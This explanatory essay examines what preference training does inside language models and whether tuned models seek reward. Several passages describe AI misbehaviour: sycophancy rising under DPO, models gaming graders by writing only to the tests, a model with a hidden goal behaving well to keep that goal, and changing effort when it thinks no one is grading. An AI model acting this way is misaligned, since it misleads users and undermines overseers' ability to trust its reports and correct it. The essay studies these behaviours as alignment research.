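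The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO left 95.2% of the weights in a 70-billion-parameter model unchanged, but the remaining 4.8% is about 3.4 billion weights, more than twice the total in the smallest InstructGPT model. In the image-classification experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for forward KL.

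### Changes inside the network

A more direct approach is to examine what the network represents. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-training methods to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using versions of the same preference dataset. They then trained crosscoders, which are tools for finding features (recurring patterns of activity) that two models share.

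All six methods preserved most of the original features but altered them in different ways. The researchers tested how easily a simple classifier could tell preferred answers from rejected ones using only the network's internal activity. KTO and GRPO made this easier, DPO and ORPO made it harder in two of the three models, and the other two methods left it about the same.

These internal changes did not consistently match changes in answer quality. On a chat benchmark, ORPO cut Llama 3.2's score from 6.33 to 2.12. DPO raised the score slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45, although it had also made preferred answers harder to tell apart from others internally.

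Methods that used the same preference data left different traces in the models. This is weak evidence against the idea that preference training switches a model internally from predicting to pleasing, since we might expect such a switch to leave similar traces whichever method was used. The models had already been through instruction tuning, so any switch might have happened then. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, and they did not alter any of the features to see how they affected behaviour.

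### Traces of next-token prediction

Pretraining leaves habits that later training doesn't fully remove. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet, and the steps for decoding it are the same whatever the message says. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

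McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the test with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The model did far better overall, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

The effect was weaker for unusual tasks. On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task, such as sorting a list in alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. The difference came back when the researchers made the lists harder to sort.

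Models have improved so much since 2024 that these percentages are a poor guide to what current ones can decode. The experiment still shows that rewarding correct answers need not remove the influence of text probability. It doesn't show that o1-preview was still trying to predict text, because any system that is unsure of its own working can benefit from favouring likely answers. This helps when reading a smudged letter but causes errors when decoding a random string. If a model's decoding favours the correct word over a more common one by 9 to 1, but the common word is 20 times as likely in ordinary writing, combining these odds gives the correct word a probability of only 31%.

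### What small average changes can hide

A change that is small on average can still matter a great deal. If tuning changes only the first word of a 200-token answer from "No" to "Yes", 99.5% of the tokens stay the same but the answer is now the opposite.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 sycophantically sided with the user. The rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Pairs that contrasted a strong model's answers with a weak model's caused more sycophancy than pairs chosen by a GPT judge, although nobody had rated the strong model's answers for agreeableness. Counting changed weights or matching tokens would not reveal such a shift, and neither would a test of general knowledge.

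### Does a model want what its training rewards?

Training optimised the model for low next-token loss in one stage and high reward in another. We could describe these losses completely and still not know what the finished model is trying to do, or whether it is trying to do anything. People often assume that a model aims at whatever it was trained for.

Alignment researcher Alex Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the best-known case for separating a system's reward from its aims. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to bin the rubbish. Those computations were probably about rubbish and bins, because that is what the robot was dealing with. If the robot later learns that the button exists, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, since training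 never strengthened any computations about it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a language model want reward. The reward appears in the loss only as a number that scales each update. The model doesn't usually see that number, and nothing in the formula requires the model to represent it. Similarly, minimising next-token loss produces a network that predicts well, but not necessarily one that wants to.

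Turner concludes that reward probably won't be the main thing such a system pursues, but doesn't rule it out. Critics think this outcome is more likely than the robot example suggests, because a language model is trained on a lot of text about tests, grading and reinforcement learning, and a reasoning model can write down thoughts about how someone will check its work. If those thoughts lead to higher scores, training strengthens them too.

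Suppose that in 10% of its answers to programming problems, a model works out what the tests check and satisfies only that. These answers pass 90% of the time, and honest attempts pass 60% of the time. If each round of training keeps only the answers that pass, the ratio of test-targeting answers to honest ones grows by half every round, and after six rounds the test-targeting answers are in the majority. The same process taught the toy model to work through its list of bits, and it doesn't require the model to start with the aim of passing tests. With enough different tasks, a high score may be the only thing that all the rewarded answers have in common.

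A different objection is that good behaviour in training doesn't show what a model's goal is. A model with an unrelated goal might produce low-loss or high-reward answers because doing so helps it keep that goal, and training would then favour it as strongly as a model whose goal was to do the task well. Reward would not be this model's target either, which agrees with Turner's main point but gives no reason to worry less about the model's behaviour.

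### A predictor playing an assistant

There are at least three ways to interpret a tuned model. One is that it is still a predictor, but now predicts what a particular character, a helpful assistant, would write.

SFT fits this reading almost by definition, because it trains a model to predict answers written by people or models acting as assistants. The reading also fits the findings that prompts with example answers work and that a small update was enough to make a tuned model behave like a base model again.

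Some researchers go further and argue that almost all the differences people attribute to RLHF come from SFT. There is some evidence for this. Lin and colleagues found a similarly small share of changed tokens in two models that had only had SFT. SFT also alters far more weights, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that it causes more forgetting. If these researchers are right, much of the debate is about the difference between predicting web pages and predicting demonstrators, and it's unclear why predicting demonstrators should be the more worrying aim.

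But "almost all" is too strong as a general rule. Much of the drop in InstructGPT's reading test scores came with reinforcement learning, Mistral 7B became poorly calibrated only after DPO, and OLMo 3 became more sycophantic during DPO. Reinforcement learning also nearly doubled OLMo 3's score on following precise instructions. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did when this argument first appeared, so its effects have probably grown.

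The predictor reading also has trouble explaining why tuned models often repeat themselves and are overconfident, since a good predictor of an assistant should spread its probability over all the things that assistant might say. Some people therefore say that a tuned model's probabilities now rate how good each continuation would be, rather than estimate what comes next. At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, the probabilities do both, because the optimum is the reference model reweighted by reward. The model is mostly a predictor when the KL penalty coefficient β is large, and reward dominates when β is very small.

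### A system that seeks reward

On another reading, training has produced a system that tries to get a high score and is helpful only because helpfulness usually scores well. Of the three readings, this is the closest to the popular picture, except that the rater may be a program or another model.

Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

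Gaming a grader doesn't prove that a model seeks reward in general. The model might have learned a few specific tricks, such as writing code that recognises a test, without representing a score that links them. A model with a few tricks should be fairly predictable, while one that pursues the score itself could find new ways to raise it, including ones nobody thought to check for. But a large enough collection of tricks could also do serious harm, so Christiano's warning doesn't depend entirely on models seeking reward in general.

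### Many behaviours, no single aim

The remaining possibility is that a tuned model has no overall aim, and that training has strengthened many separate behaviours, such as apologising, working through a problem step by step, agreeing with the user and checking code against tests. The context would then determine which of them appear.

This reading is closest to Turner's account, and it helps explain the uneven results. OLMo 3 got better at following precise instructions while its chat score fell. Its DPO stage increased sycophancy, although the developers had chosen the preference pairs to improve reasoning and other skills. Tuned models predict people's choices well in some games and badly in others.

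The view that a trained model has a mixture of habits rather than a single aim is the hardest to prove wrong, because almost any mixture of results is compatible with it. The mixture also may not be stable. Separate habits can be enough for short tasks, but training on long projects rewards a model for keeping track of one objective and choosing its actions accordingly. This could turn a collection of habits into something more like a goal.

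### Telling the readings apart

Ordinary use can't separate the three readings, because a helpful answer is what the assistant character would write, what earns a high score and what training has made habitual. Researchers need situations in which the three come apart:

| Situation | Predictor of a character | Reward seeker | Separate behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt describes a new kind of flaw in the grader | Exploits it only if the character would cheat | Exploits it | Exploits it only if it resembles a flaw seen in training |
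| The prompt changes the character but not the grading | Changes its behaviour to suit the character | Still goes for the high score | Changes in some respects and not in others |
| Nothing suggests that anyone will grade the answer | Behaves as usual | May make less effort or behave differently | Mostly behaves as usual |

The tests in the first row would have to use flaws that never occurred in training, because if a model exploits a familiar flaw, we learn only that training rewarded it for doing so. The best evidence for reward seeking would be a model that finds an unfamiliar flaw, exploits it despite clear instructions not to, and does the same across tasks as different as programming and creative writing.

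Behaviour alone can still mislead. A predictor might play a character who cares about scores, perhaps because its training text contains many stories about AI systems that cheat. It would then look like a reward seeker in most tests. A capable reward seeker might also assume that someone is always grading it, which would hide the difference in the third row.

Work on the network's internals could help with both problems. If researchers found a feature that represented the expected score, they could suppress it. A reward seeker should then become less goal-directed on many unrelated tasks, a model with separate behaviours should lose at most a few of them, and a predictor should keep playing its character. Probes that only detect information, like those of Sinha and colleagues, can't distinguish these cases, because a model may represent what a grader would score highly without acting on it.

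Running the tests on every intermediate version of an open model such as OLMo 3 would also help. If the SFT version were the first to exploit new flaws, the most likely cause would be imitation of the example answers. If this behavior appeared only during reinforcement learning, and spread to tasks on which the model had never been rewarded, the case for reward seeking would be much stronger.
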